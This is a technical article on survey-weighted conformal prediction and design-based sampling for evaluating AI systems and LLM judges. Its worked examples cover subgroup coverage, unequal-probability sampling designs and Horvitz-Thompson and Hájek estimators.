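# Survey-weighted coverage guarantees for AI evaluation: certifying subgroup reliability when test items or respondents are sampled unequally

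## Two kinds of interval and the assumption behind each

Evaluating an AI system usually means scoring its output on a list of questions, tasks or conversations. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators grade a sample and use it to estimate the rest. They often make the sample uneven on purpose, adding extra items from a rare language or a risky topic, or extra answers that an automatic check flagged as doubtful. Survey statisticians have worked with uneven samples since the 1930s. Their basic tool is the survey weight, which is the inverse of an item's chance of being sampled. A survey-weighted coverage guarantee is a promise, calculated with these weights, that a stated range will contain the true grade for at least, say, 90% of the items in a group. Machine-learning researchers normally get such guarantees from conformal prediction, which assumes almost nothing about the data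 except that graded and ungraded items are exchangeable, as they would be under simple random sampling but are not under uneven sampling.

Suppose a company's assistant handled 20,000 customer conversations last month. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 1 to 5, and human experts grade 400 of the answers on the same scale. The 20,000 conversations are the finite population, the complete and fixed list of units that the evaluation covers. The company wants to draw conclusions about each subgroup, such as the conversations in Portuguese.

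An evaluation that uses an LLM judge can't simply report the judge's average, because the raw share of answers the judge marks correct is in general a biased estimate of the share humans would mark correct (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025). The size of the problem also varies with what the judge is rating. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. In a simulated case in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a judge's preference for long answers hides almost all of a real 1.5-point improvement, because the improved answers are shorter. The paper's correction works even when the judge's bias is unknown, but the answers for hand-grading must be chosen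 at random.

### A range for the mean and a range for one answer

Suppose the experts grade 100 Portuguese answers and find a mean of 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The company might want a confidence interval, which is a range meant to contain a population quantity, in this case the mean grade of all its Portuguese answers. Or it might want a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain one unit's outcome, in this case the grade an expert would give to one ungraded answer.

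One formula yields both. According to NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a reference page from the US standards institute, the range for the mean of m new observations, given n old ones with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/m),

where t is a constant close to 2 for 95% intervals. Setting m to 1 gives the prediction interval for a single grade. Letting m grow without limit removes the second term and leaves the confidence interval for the mean. With the numbers above, the confidence interval is 4.1 ± 0.16 and the prediction interval is 4.1 ± 1.6. If the experts grade 400 Portuguese answers instead of 100, the first shrinks to ± 0.08 while the second barely moves, to ± 1.57. More labels pin down the mean, but they do nothing to make individual answers more alike.

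Even people who work with data professionally mix up the two kinds of interval. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants who saw only the precision of an estimate could substantially overestimate a treatment's effect, while those who also saw how much individual outcomes vary judged it more accurately. In two earlier experiments, reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people shown 95% confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment than people shown 95% prediction intervals. Neither study concerned AI scores, but readers could misread a line such as "Portuguese: 4.1 ± 0.16" in an evaluation report in the same way.

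The company needs the interval for the mean to choose between two assistants, and the prediction interval to use the judge's score in place of an expert's grade on one sensitive conversation. The formula works poorly for the prediction interval. It gives a range of 4.1 ± 1.6, which runs up to 5.7 on a scale that ends at 5. Its constant t is valid only if grades follow a bell curve, and grades on a five-point scale don't.

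### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed over several decades, produces prediction intervals without assuming a bell curve. The most common version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it in four steps, which the company would apply as follows.

1. Fit a rule that predicts the expert's grade from the judge's score, using graded answers set aside for the purpose. The rule can be crude. It can even be the judge's own score.
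2. Take n other graded answers, the calibration sample. For each, compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly the outcome fits the prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error, the distance between the expert's grade and the predicted one.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, sort the n scores from small to large, and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
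4. For a new answer, report the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

A toy case has nine calibration answers and a target of 80%, so α is 0.2. The nine absolute errors, sorted, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest error, 1.2. If the rule predicts 3.6 for a new answer, the interval runs from 2.4 to 4.8. If experts give only whole grades, the interval contains 3 and 4.

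The proof uses a tenth score, the absolute error of the new answer, which is unknown until the answer is graded. It assumes that the ten scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it is one of the eight smallest with probability 8/10. This happens exactly when it does not exceed the eighth smallest of the original nine, because at most seven of the nine then lie below it. So the interval contains the expert's grade with probability 80%. In general, the probability is k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

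The "+1" matters in small samples. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) gives an example with the sample values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 75%. The ordinary 75th percentile is 3, but by the rank argument a fifth value falls at or below the third of four only 3 times in 5. The corrected rule uses 4 instead, which raises this to 4 times in 5. The correction also means that small samples can't support high targets. If the company wants 95% coverage from nine labels, the rule needs the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the only interval that guarantees 95% coverage is the whole scale. A narrower interval at 95% requires at least 19 labels.

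The argument holds for any prediction rule and any distribution of errors, though a poor rule has large errors and so gets wide intervals. Exchangeability is needed only for the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any rank, and the rest of the argument is counting.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on judges of this kind. They took 1,600 summaries with human ratings, split them at random into calibration and test halves 30 times, and aimed for 90% coverage. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method produced intervals for a summary's consistency that were 0.69 points wide on average and contained the human rating 90.9% of the time. For coherence, the same method covered 89.6%, but its intervals were 2.62 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points. Coverage was close to the target in both cases,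 but the coherence intervals were too wide to tell the user much.

Some of their other results fall well short of the target. One of the nine methods covered only 69% to 79% on four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each. Random halves of a fixed dataset are exchangeable, and averaging over 30 splits removes most of the random variation, so some condition of the theorem must have failed in practice to produce a gap that large. Reusing calibration data to tune the predictor would be enough to cause such a gap.

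A more ambitious use is certification. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks an AI system each question ten times, groups the answers that agree and ranks the groups by frequency. The nonconformity score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the 90% threshold on 500 calibration questions of school mathematics was 1, so the prediction set needed only the most frequent answer, which was acceptable for 95.6% of 500 further questions. On harder tasks the threshold rises, and the prediction set can then include a flag that the right answer may not be among the ten. The paper's main "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions with a score of 1 divided by n+1. It was 94.6% for the mathematics questions and 69.9% for programming problems, which had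 only 82 calibration items.

That certificate contains both kinds of interval. The set of answers returned for one question is a prediction set. The reliability level estimates the share of all such questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable. Because that share is a population quantity, Mouzouni adds a one-sided 95% confidence bound, which is 92.9% for mathematics and 61.4% for programming. Reading the 69.9% estimate for programming as a floor would overstate the bound by more than eight points.

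### Marginal, subgroup and realised coverage

The probability in the rank proof is an average over all the units that might come next and all the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The company in the example cares about a narrower range of both units and samples.

Subgroup coverage is the same chance, restricted to units in one predefined subgroup. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations are in Portuguese, and a single threshold of 1.2 points applies to all 20,000. The judge's error stays within the threshold for 16,600 of the 18,000 other conversations (92.2%), but for only 1,400 of the 2,000 Portuguese ones (70%). Overall coverage is 18,000 out of 20,000, exactly the promised 90%. The guarantee holds even though the intervals miss for 30% of Portuguese conversations, because higher coverage in the larger group offsets the shortfall.

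Real data show a milder version of this. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 American adults in a Pew Research Center panel had answered a five-level question about the expected impact of AI. They applied split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target and checked 12 subgroups defined by race and education over 100 random splits. With their strongest predictor, overall coverage was 90.5%, and subgroup coverage averaged over the splits ranged from 86.7%, for Black college graduates, to 92.3%. Within a single split, the best and worst subgroups differed by 13.5 points on average. Much of that gap is probably noise, since a small subgroup had only about 45 people in the test data. But an evaluator has only one sample and cannot tell from it whether a subgroup's shortfall is real or noise.

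Realised coverage is the share of units covered by the intervals from one particular calibration sample. Once the experts have graded their answers, the threshold is fixed, and the intervals built on it might cover 93% of the population, or 86%. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives how this share varies from one calibration sample to the next. For scores without ties, the share follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), the figure from the rank proof. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the marginal guarantee controls only this mean.

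Realised coverage can vary widely from one calibration sample to another. In the toy case with nine labels and a promise of 80%, about one calibration sample in fourteen gives intervals that cover less than 60% of future answers. With 50 labels and a target of 90%, Mouzouni calculates that realised coverage falls below 85% with a probability of about 0.11. With 500 labels, its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, which most evaluators could accept. But those 500 labels may include only 50 in Portuguese. Certifying a subgroup means stating, at a given confidence level, that its coverage is no worse than a given bound. For that, the company needs to know about realised coverage within the subgroup, where the rank proof offers the least assurance.

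### Where the randomness comes from

In *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) distinguish two views of what is random in a probability statement. In model-based inference, the outcomes are random. The company would treat its 20,000 conversations as draws from an endless stream of possible conversations, and exchangeability would be a claim about that stream, which nobody can inspect. Aronow and his co-authors call such notions "largely allegorical".

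Design-based inference, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys, treats the outcomes as fixed. Each of the 20,000 answers has a grade that the experts would give it, whether or not they ever read it. Only the evaluator's selection of 400 answers is random. The evaluator knows the selection probabilities because they were set in advance by the evaluator, which leaves much less to take on trust.

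It still assumes that each answer, and each grade, is fixed. Aronow and colleagues use the example of a researcher who puts ten historical rebel groups in Colombia in random order and surveys the first three about their membership. Treating the third group's answer as fixed assumes that it doesn't depend on which other groups the researcher contacted, or in what order. Similarly, an expert who has just read ten terrible answers may be kinder to the eleventh, in which case that answer has no single fixed grade. Shuffling the order and giving graders a firm rubric help, but they don't remove the assumption.

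Simple random sampling, in which every set of 400 conversations has the same chance of selection, satisfies both views. It is equivalent to shuffling all 20,000 conversations and grading the first 400, with the 401st as the new unit. Every order is equally likely, so the 401 scores are exchangeable, whatever the fixed scores are. The rank proof therefore applies unchanged, with the probability coming from the shuffle rather than from an endless stream of conversations. Mouzouni similarly observes that hand-picking benchmark items can break exchangeability between calibration and use, while random subsampling from a fixed dataset ensures it within that dataset, however unusual the dataset is.

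Evaluators often have good reasons to sample in some other way. Kim considers a judge that predicts expert grades well on one set of 500 items and poorly on another 500. In Kim's calculation, the cheapest way to match the precision of 200 human grades is to have humans grade about 33 items from the first set and 61 from the second. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's confidence to guide human audits, and warns that heavy auditing of low-confidence outputs can underrepresent errors among confident ones.

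What unequal selection does to a conformal threshold is easy to see with round numbers. Say the judge is confident about 16,000 of the conversations, and there its error is spread evenly between 0 and 1 point. For the 4,000 doubtful ones the error is spread evenly between 0 and 3 points. The threshold that covers 90% of the population is 1.5, since it takes in all of the first group and half of the second. (Ignore sampling noise and the "+1" for the moment.)

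Now the experts grade 200 conversations from each group. Doubtful conversations make up half of the sample instead of a fifth, and the ordinary recipe gives a threshold of 2.4. The intervals cover 96% of the population, which is safe, but intervals that wide are nearly useless on a five-point scale. If the experts had favored the easy cases and graded 380 confident conversations and 20 doubtful ones, the threshold would have been 0.93. The intervals would then have covered 81% of the population instead of 90%, and only 31% of the doubtful conversations. Survey statisticians call sampling informative when the chance of selection is related to the outcome or to the prediction error, as it is here. The rank proof's one assumption fails because the new conversation comes from the whole population, while the calibration scores come from a distorted version of it. The new score is therefore no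 longer equally likely to take any rank.

The exchangeability assumption is easy to overlook. Wieczorek notes that several well-known conformal papers test their methods on records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey and appear to treat those records as exchangeable, although this US health survey has a documented complex sampling design.

From the design-based view, nothing has gone wrong, because the evaluator drew a probability sample, in which every unit had a known, nonzero inclusion probability. In the evenly divided sample, that probability was 200/16,000, or 1 in 80, for a confident conversation and 200/4,000, or 1 in 20, for a doubtful one, so the survey weights are 80 and 20. The correct threshold of 1.5 covers all 200 confident conversations and about 100 of the 200 doubtful ones, which is 75% of the sample. With the weights applied, it covers 200 × 80 + 100 × 20 = 18,000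 out of 20,000 conversations, which is the true 90%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the standard survey estimator of a total or mean, is based on this idea of multiplying each sampled outcome by its weight.

A weighted share is right on average over possible samples, but this is a weaker result than the rank proof, which gave an exact probability with as few as nine labels and also picked the threshold. The literature doesn't fully agree on how far this gap has closed. Wieczorek proved in 2023 that thresholds computed with survey weights keep the exact guarantee when the evaluator makes independent draws with replacement, a design that few evaluators use, but did not prove it for unequal sampling without replacement. Three years later, Rafe and Das still described formal guarantees for survey-weighted conformal calibration as an open problem. The company, with its 400 grades and its Portuguese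 subgroup, needs to know whether known selection probabilities can replace exchangeability as the basis for a guarantee.

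## Drawing test items and respondents with known probabilities

The evaluator has to set the selection probabilities before anyone grades an answer. The steps, in order, are to list the population, fix the subgroups, choose an inclusion probability for every unit, draw the sample, and record all the probabilities, including those of the units left out. These steps take little work compared with grading, but mistakes in them are very hard to fix once the grades are in.

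### The list and its subgroups

The list must contain every unit the final claim will cover. For a benchmark, the list is the file of questions, and for the company with the customer assistant, it is the log of last month's 20,000 conversations. A unit is whatever receives one grade. If graders compare two answers and pick the better one, the unit is the pair, and the evaluator should sample pairs. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) proved in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* that, for a given number of comparisons, sampling pairs directly with well-chosen probabilities gives a more precise estimate than sampling single items and comparing them all with one another.

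The list also limits the claim. According to the news site Executive Gov, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Inclusion probabilities support statements only about the fixed set, because nobody drew the benchmark from a list of all similar questions.

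*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) assumes that the reporting categories divide the population into subgroups of known size. That requires a label on every unit, graded or not. "Conversations in Portuguese" can therefore be a subgroup, but "conversations in which the expert found an error" can't, because that label exists only for graded conversations. The evaluator also has to choose the subgroups before seeing any outcomes. An evaluator who searches through 40 subgroups after the grading, each with a 95% confidence interval, should expect about two of the intervals to miss the true value, and those two may well be the ones that look interesting.

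### Why evaluators sample unequally

Suppose one subgroup of a benchmark contains 1,000 questions, and the evaluator can grade only 200 answers. Based on earlier models' results, 200 of the questions are hard and 800 are easy. The evaluator draws 100 questions at random from each group. Each hard question then has an inclusion probability of 100/200 = 0.5 and a survey weight of 2, and each easy question has an inclusion probability of 100/800 = 0.125 and a weight of 8. The weights of the 200 graded answers add up to 100 × 2 + 100 × 8 = 1,000, the size of the subgroup.

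Half of the items in this sample are hard, compared with a fifth of those in the subgroup. This difference need not bias the estimate, because an unbiased estimate requires only that every unit have a nonzero inclusion probability. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call the idea that a sample should resemble its population "completely misleading". Business surveys, for example, have long selected firms roughly in proportion to their number of employees, because large firms contribute more to the uncertainty of a total.

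One reason to sample unequally in AI evaluation is that failures are rare. If an assistant fails in one conversation out of 1,000, a simple random sample of 400 has about a two in three chance of containing no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore uses a method that estimates where failures concentrate, samples mostly from there and corrects with weights. The method also takes a share of its draws from the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed ten.

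Small subgroups are another reason. A simple random sample of 400 conversations includes about 40 in Portuguese, and the company may want 100.

Evaluation can also be expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2022 figure of $9,337 in API credits to run a single model on HELM, a large benchmark suite, and expert grading of open-ended answers adds to that. Neyman showed in 1934 that a fixed number of labels gives the most precise estimate when each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example with 16,000 conversations on which the judge is confident and 4,000 on which it is doubtful, the standard deviation of the judge's errors is three times as large in the doubtful group. To estimate the average error, 400 labels should therefore be split 16,000 × 1 to 4,000 × 3, or about 229 to 171. Allocating by size alone would give 320 and 80.

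The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations before grading, but the consistency of a weaker model's answers can substitute for them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a weaker model answer every question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used its consistency to decide how many labels each group should get. This matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under simple random sampling. On another benchmark, the method reduced the mean squared error to 84% of that of simple random sampling, and knowing the true standard deviations would have reduced it only to 83%.

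They also tried giving each question its own sampling probability, based on the weaker model's uncertainty, but this did no better than simple random sampling. The weaker model is sometimes confident about a question that the stronger one finds difficult. Such a question gets a tiny probability and therefore a huge weight, so it can dominate the estimate if it is sampled, which makes coarse groups safer.

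### Five ways to draw

Simple random sampling gives each of the 1,000 questions an inclusion probability of 0.2. It needs only the list of questions, and the ordinary conformal guarantee holds. But the mix of questions in the sample varies by chance, and the number of hard ones averages 40 and usually falls between 30 and 50.

Stratified sampling, the design in the 1,000-question example, splits the list into groups called strata and draws a simple random sample within each. It guarantees the number of labels in every stratum and keeps the units within a stratum exchangeable. It needs only a category for each unit, so it is the natural choice when there are few subgroups. Too many strata leave too few labels in each. Liu and colleagues got better results with five strata than with two, three or eight.

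Sometimes the evaluator has a number for each unit instead of a category. Sampling with probability proportional to size sets the inclusion probability to

π = n × (size of the unit) / (sum of all sizes),

where n is the sample size. "Size" can be anything that tracks how much a unit matters. If hard questions have a difficulty score of 4 and easy ones a score of 1, the scores add up to 1,600 and the formula gives 200 × 4/1,600 = 0.5 and 200 × 1/1,600 = 0.125, the same probabilities as before. Where the formula gives more than 1, the evaluator takes the unit with certainty. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which measures amounts of money described in administrative texts, combines this design with stratification. It groups the texts by how three language models voted on them, samples within each group in proportion to the amount of money, and takes the 71 largest research grants and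 commitments in full.

One way to make such a draw is to lay the units end to end in random order, each as a segment of length π. The evaluator picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then takes the unit at that point and at every step of length 1 after it. Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026) build a more elaborate design on this procedure in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*. For very large logs, *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) gives each item a random index that tends to be higher for larger items, and keeps the n items with the highest indices. This is fast, but the resulting probabilities are only approximately proportional to size, and the approximation worsens as the sample takes up more of the log.

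Poisson sampling selects each unit independently with its own probability π. It is the easiest unequal design to program, and it can run on conversations as they arrive. The chance that two given units both enter the sample is the product of their probabilities. Its drawback is a random sample size. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 for the 1,000 questions, the average sample size is 200, but 180 or 220 would be unremarkable. A budget for exactly 200 grades could therefore be too small or partly unused.

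Conditional Poisson sampling repeats the whole set of coin flips until it selects exactly 200 questions. Discarding sets of any other size shifts the inclusion probabilities slightly, so the coins must first be adjusted using an algorithm from 1994. The number of hard questions still varies, unlike in the stratified design.

### What a fixed sample size is worth

Poisson sampling has become the usual choice in recent machine-learning work on choosing which items to label. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, argue for replacing it with conditional Poisson sampling. An extreme case shows why. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions correctly and the evaluator flips a coin with probability 0.2 for each. Every correct answer in the sample then counts as five. If 190 questions come up, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the model's accuracy is 95%, and if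 210 come up, it is 105%. All of this error comes from the sample size. (Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 would also cure this case.)

They proved that, for any set of inclusion probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the fixed-size design has a variance no larger than the Poisson design's when the population and the sample are large. The result applies to estimates that start with a model's predictions for every unit and correct them using the sampled labels. Any extra variance under the Poisson design comes from its random sample size. This extra variance disappears when the predictions are right on average for every kind of unit, because an additional label then doesn't change the estimate on average.

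The experiments covered 14 settings, with 5,000 repetitions each and between 100 and 1,000 labels. Fixing the sample size reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error, by a statistically significant 3% to 30% in six settings, and never raised it significantly. The reductions of 13% or more came from simulated data and from a predictor that the researchers had deliberately miscalibrated. The reductions were 3% and 4% with a more natural source of bias, an income model trained on Californians and applied to Alabama and Oregon. On four datasets from earlier work, the two designs performed about equally. An evaluator with a decent judge therefore gains little precision from fixing the sample size, and the better reason to do it is that the sample fits the budget.

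The choice of probabilities matters far more. Compared with simple random sampling, conditional Poisson sampling reduced the error by 9% to 42% in eight of the ten settings with real data. In another, it raised the error by 86%. In that setting, the researchers had decided whom to sample using a miscalibrated predictor, which put approval of Donald Trump at 65% when the true figure was 30%. The method took at most 17 seconds to set up in these experiments, but drawing 10,000 units from ten million would require storing a table of about 800 gigabytes in memory.

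Whichever design the evaluator uses, the software should store an inclusion probability for every unit on the list. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a library whose samplers return the inclusion probabilities with the selection whenever the probabilities are unequal. With a full record, anyone can check that no probability is zero and that they add up to the planned sample size. A prediction interval for an ungraded answer may also depend on that answer's own weight. Recomputing the probabilities later can be impossible, for example if they came from the uncertainty scores of a judge that has since been updated. The software should also store the random seed and the code, because the margin of error depends on how likely two units are to enter the sample together.

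### A million transactions from 3,753

AMLworld is a synthetic set of bank transfers for testing money-laundering detectors. One of its test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. Testing a language model requires a separate prompt for each transaction, describing the transfers around it, so a full run takes over a million prompts. A simple random sample of 3,753 would contain four or five illicit transactions, too few to measure how well a model detects them. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) builds a sample of the same size with very unequal probabilities. It keeps all the illicit transactions and the 363 benign ones that a set of conventional detectors scored as most suspicious, then splits the remaining benign transactions into three strata by difficulty and draws 713 from each.

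| Stratum | Transactions | Drawn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 1,251 | 1,251 | 1 |
| Benign, suspicious | 363 | 363 | 1 |
| Benign, lowest third by difficulty | 334,638 | 713 | 469 |
| Benign, middle third | 344,779 | 713 | 484 |
| Benign, highest third | 334,638 | 713 | 469 |

Keeping every illicit case is possible only because the labels already exist, and the main expense here is getting the model's answers. A company whose experts still have to supply the labels doesn't know in advance which cases are failures, so it can't keep them all and can only sample more heavily where it expects them.

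The weights can greatly change the reported score. Detectors are usually scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) and recall (the share of illicit transactions that are flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A useless classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. One in three transactions in the sample is illicit, so without weights the classifier's precision is 33.3% and its F1 is 50%. With the weights, the 2,502 benign transactions count as 1,014,418, so precision falls to 0.123% and F1 to 0.246%, exactly the values on the full test set.

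Seven open-weight language models had weighted F1 scores of 0.230% to 0.253% for detecting money laundering, about the same as flagging every transaction. Their unweighted scores of 41% to 51% could be mistaken for modest ability. The prompts may partly explain the poor performance, since they never marked which transaction to judge and omitted it in 324 of the 3,753 cases.

Nitarach and colleagues checked the accuracy of the weighted scores using two families of conventional detectors whose results on the full test set they could compute. They used one family to define the strata and tested the other, drawing 500 samples for each combination on this test set and a second one. The root-mean-square error of F1 was between 0.00 and 2.58 percentage points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 when they drew the benign transactions uniformly and weighted them. The 95% confidence intervals contained the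 true F1 in 99.6% to 100% of draws, but they were very wide, at 27 to 55 points on average.

The 55-point intervals are for the detector whose estimates had an error of 0.00. It raised no false alarms outside the 363 suspicious transactions, so every draw gave the right answer, an F1 of about 68%. But an evaluator who sees only the sample can't rule out false alarms among the transactions that weren't drawn. If the detector flags none of the 713 transactions drawn from a stratum of 334,638, it could still flag about 3,000 of the others, at the strict confidence level that the method applies to each stratum. Over three strata, that allows about 9,000 false alarms, compared with 1,251 illicit transactions in total, so the F1 could be as low as 13%, and the evaluator could certify only that figure. Uniform sampling of the benign transactions had larger errors but gave narrower intervals in this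 case (40 points), because it needs one such worst-case allowance instead of three.

### Items with no chance of selection

The 713 sampled benign transactions can represent more than 300,000 because each of the million benign transactions had at least a 0.2% chance of selection. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every unit's inclusion probability be greater than zero. A unit with probability zero has no weight, since 1/0 is undefined, and, more importantly, its grade cannot affect the sample. Suppose someone removes 50 hard questions from the 1,000 before the draw because they take too long to grade. The model's true accuracy on the subgroup can then differ by up to five points, depending on how it does on those 50, without any change in the graded answers. No weighting of the other 950 questions can recover the missing ones, but the evaluator can report the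 five-point range or limit the claim to the 950.

Whether an inclusion probability of zero harms an estimate depends on the quantity being estimated. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, 391 texts have a zero probability because the size measure used for sampling, the amount of money, isn't positive for them. If they really involve no money, excluding them doesn't change a total in dollars, but an estimate of the share of texts about research would miss all 391.

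Hand-picked benchmark subsets give most questions a selection probability of zero. Their makers choose questions by content or, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains, by how previously tested models answered them, and then predict the full score. The prediction may be good, but it relies on new models behaving like old ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which no such method consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the prediction, as new models usually are.

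Hand-picking has an advantage for very small subsets. According to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), ten questions chosen by a method called tinyBenchmarks from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, can reliably rank two models whose scores differ by 12.5 points, while ten random questions require a difference of 20. With 500 questions, both require a difference of 2 points, so the random subset ranks models just as well and also has known probabilities. However, *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that a random subset is right on average over many draws, but a benchmark that fixes one subset for all models depends on the luck of that draw.

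In live traffic, some conversations have zero probability of selection when experts review only those that drew a complaint or an automatic flag. The company can easily fix this by reviewing every flagged conversation, with probability 1, and adding a random sample of the rest. This gives a probability sample with the same structure as AMLworld-Compact.

### People instead of questions

An evaluator has a complete list of benchmark questions but may not have one of the people needed as raters or survey respondents, and people can decline to take part. Sampling people requires a sampling frame, which is a list to draw them from. A company has one for its account holders, but there may be no usable list of, say, all adults who speak Portuguese.

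Survey statisticians often avoid this problem by sampling in stages. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) uses the example of schoolchildren. The researcher draws schools first and then children within each selected school, so only those schools have to provide a list of names. A child's inclusion probability is the school's probability times the child's probability once the school is selected. If a school has a 1 in 20 chance of selection and the researcher then draws 1 in 10 of its children, each child has a 1 in 200 chance and a weight of 200. Children at a school missing from the frame have an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

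Some sampled people will refuse to respond. The probability of getting an answer from someone is the inclusion probability, which the evaluator sets, times the probability that the person agrees to respond, which the evaluator has to estimate. For volunteers who sign up on their own, the whole product is unknown.

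## Estimating a subgroup's score and its margin of error

The earlier subgroup of 1,000 questions has 200 hard ones and 800 easy ones, and the sample is a random draw of 100 from each. Suppose the model correctly answers 40 of the 100 hard questions and 90 of the 100 easy ones. Counting every answer equally gives an accuracy of 130/200, or 65%, with a textbook 95% confidence interval of 58% to 72%. But the sample overrepresents hard questions, so the true accuracy is probably near 80%. Grading more answers in the same proportions would make the interval more misleading, because it would narrow around 65%.

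### The weighted mean

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability. Write yᵢ for the outcome of unit i (here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), πᵢ for its inclusion probability and N for the number of units in the subgroup. The estimated mean is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled units. With weights of 2 and 8, the estimate is (40 × 2 + 90 × 8)/1,000 = 80%.

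The proof that this is right on average takes two lines. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The sum can then run over all N units, and the average value of sᵢ is πᵢ, so

E[θ̂] = (1/N) · Σ E[sᵢ] · yᵢ/πᵢ

= (1/N) · Σ πᵢ · yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ,

which is the subgroup's true mean. Nothing in the proof depends on how the outcomes are distributed or on how large the sample is. The outcome can also be anything the grader records, including whether a prediction interval contained the grade, which is how an auditor estimates coverage.

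The formula needs N, which is unknown when only the graders can tell which subgroup a unit belongs to. A company may want a score for conversations that contain a medical question, and learn which ones do only when an expert reads them. It can then estimate N by the sum of the weights wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, which gives the Hájek estimator:

θ̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The subgroup's estimated score is a ratio of two random quantities, so it has a small bias. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible compared with the margin of error.

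The Hájek version is often better even when N is known, because it removes most of the error that comes from a random sample size. A subgroup's sample size is random even under simple random sampling. For example, a sample of 400 conversations might contain 33 or 47 in Portuguese.

The Horvitz-Thompson version is better when the outcome is roughly proportional to the inclusion probability. Suppose the company wants to estimate the average refund its assistant promised, and it samples conversations in proportion to order value. If refunds are a nearly constant share of order value, yᵢ/πᵢ is nearly the same for every conversation and the estimate hardly changes from one sample to the next. Dividing by the sum of the weights would only add noise. Accuracies and grades are rarely proportional to the inclusion probability, so Hájek is the safer default for them. The choice makes no difference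 for the 1,000 questions, because the weights in that design always add up to 1,000.

### The margin of error

The variance of the estimate involves the joint inclusion probability πᵢⱼ, the chance that units i and j both enter the sample. The covariance of sᵢ and sⱼ is πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ, and since the outcomes are fixed,

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) · (yᵢ/πᵢ) · (yⱼ/πⱼ).

The double sum covers all pairs in the subgroup, including each unit paired with itself, for which πᵢᵢ = πᵢ. The evaluator sees only the sampled pairs, but dividing each sampled pair's term by πᵢⱼ gives an unbiased estimate of the double sum, by the same argument as before.

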